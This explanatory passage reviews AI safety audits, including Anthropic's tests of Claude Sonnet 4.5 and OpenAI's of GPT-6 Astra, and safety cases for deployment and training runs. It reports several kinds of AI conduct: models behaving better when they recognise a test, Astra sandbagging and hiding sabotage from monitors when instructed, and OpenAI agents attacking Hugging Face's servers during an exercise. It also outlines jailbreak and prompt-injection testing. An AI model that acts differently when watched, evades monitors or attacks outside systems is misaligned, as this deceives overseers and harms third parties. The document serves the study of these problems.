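Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, used interpretability to correct test results. The model behaved well in tests, but its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. Researchers therefore identified internal signals connected with recognising artificial situations, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests, so the model's good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising that it was being tested. Later work on the same model with the Jacobian lens, described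 earlier, also suggested this.

The repeated tests don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppressing a signal may leave other signs of the test intact, which could make the model look too good. It may also disrupt the model, as steering can, and make it look too bad. The experiment was still useful because it showed that the original results deserved less weight. Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be better aligned than its earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested the model, and its awareness of being tested complicated their conclusions too.

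OpenAI's audit of GPT-6 Astra used a different mix of checks. To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI had attacking models write a fixed set of prompts, half of which came from an attacker that had not been used to produce Astra's training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns. These were not used in training either, and they were quite different from the attackers that were. Astra did well on both tests, which is better evidence of general robustness than a good score against attackers used in training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that guard the released product, so the results apply to the policy alone.

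The figures for prompt injection are harder to interpret. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses for adversarial training, so the test was closer to what the model had trained on. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, an outside red-teaming company, attack the model.

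OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) relies mainly on the chain of thought for evidence about what Astra was thinking, and it reports that the chain of thought has become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But one of those tests, the Codex replay, relied on the same kind of monitor, so it isn't independent evidence. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

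Outside testers confirmed less than OpenAI claimed. Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence. The AI Security Institute's hacking simulations more strongly support the claim that Astra follows explicit restrictions than the claim that it respects unstated limits.

The overview's main conclusions are mostly comparisons. It describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, more robust than its predecessors and safer in high-risk situations. It doesn't combine the evidence into an estimate of how often Astra will cause serious harm, and a model can improve on its predecessor in every respect without being safe enough. OpenAI dealt with some of the remaining uncertainty by monitoring all use of Astra with software tools. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and the monitoring as a supplement.

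### Putting the argument in writing

Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases to organise this kind of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. As well as listing test results, the developer has to explain how they support the claim and which assumptions connect the two.

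To support a claim about how often dangerous answers reach patients, the hospital would use the assistant's failure rate and the gate's miss rate. A diagram of the argument would show that both rates depend on the same guideline, which is therefore the first thing to check.

Doubts about the assumptions in a safety case also add up. If an argument needs five assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, and is about 77% if they are independent. Shared causes of failure can raise this chance, because assumptions that tend to fail together also tend to hold together. But when several checks are meant to back each other up, shared causes make it more likely that they all fail at once.

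Developers or regulators could also require a safety case before a training run continues. A check just before release comes too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers during an internal exercise. OpenAI then began requiring a model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and restricting its use for a period afterward. It also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards.

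A safety case for a training run would be harder to write than one for a finished model. Training keeps changing the network, so a test of one version may not apply to a later one. Developers would have to repeat the checks during training, and each repetition would give them another chance to adjust the training in response to the results. They could avoid some of this by basing the case on containment, such as cutting the model off from the internet, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned so far. They would then have to show that the containment would hold even if the model became better at escaping during the run.
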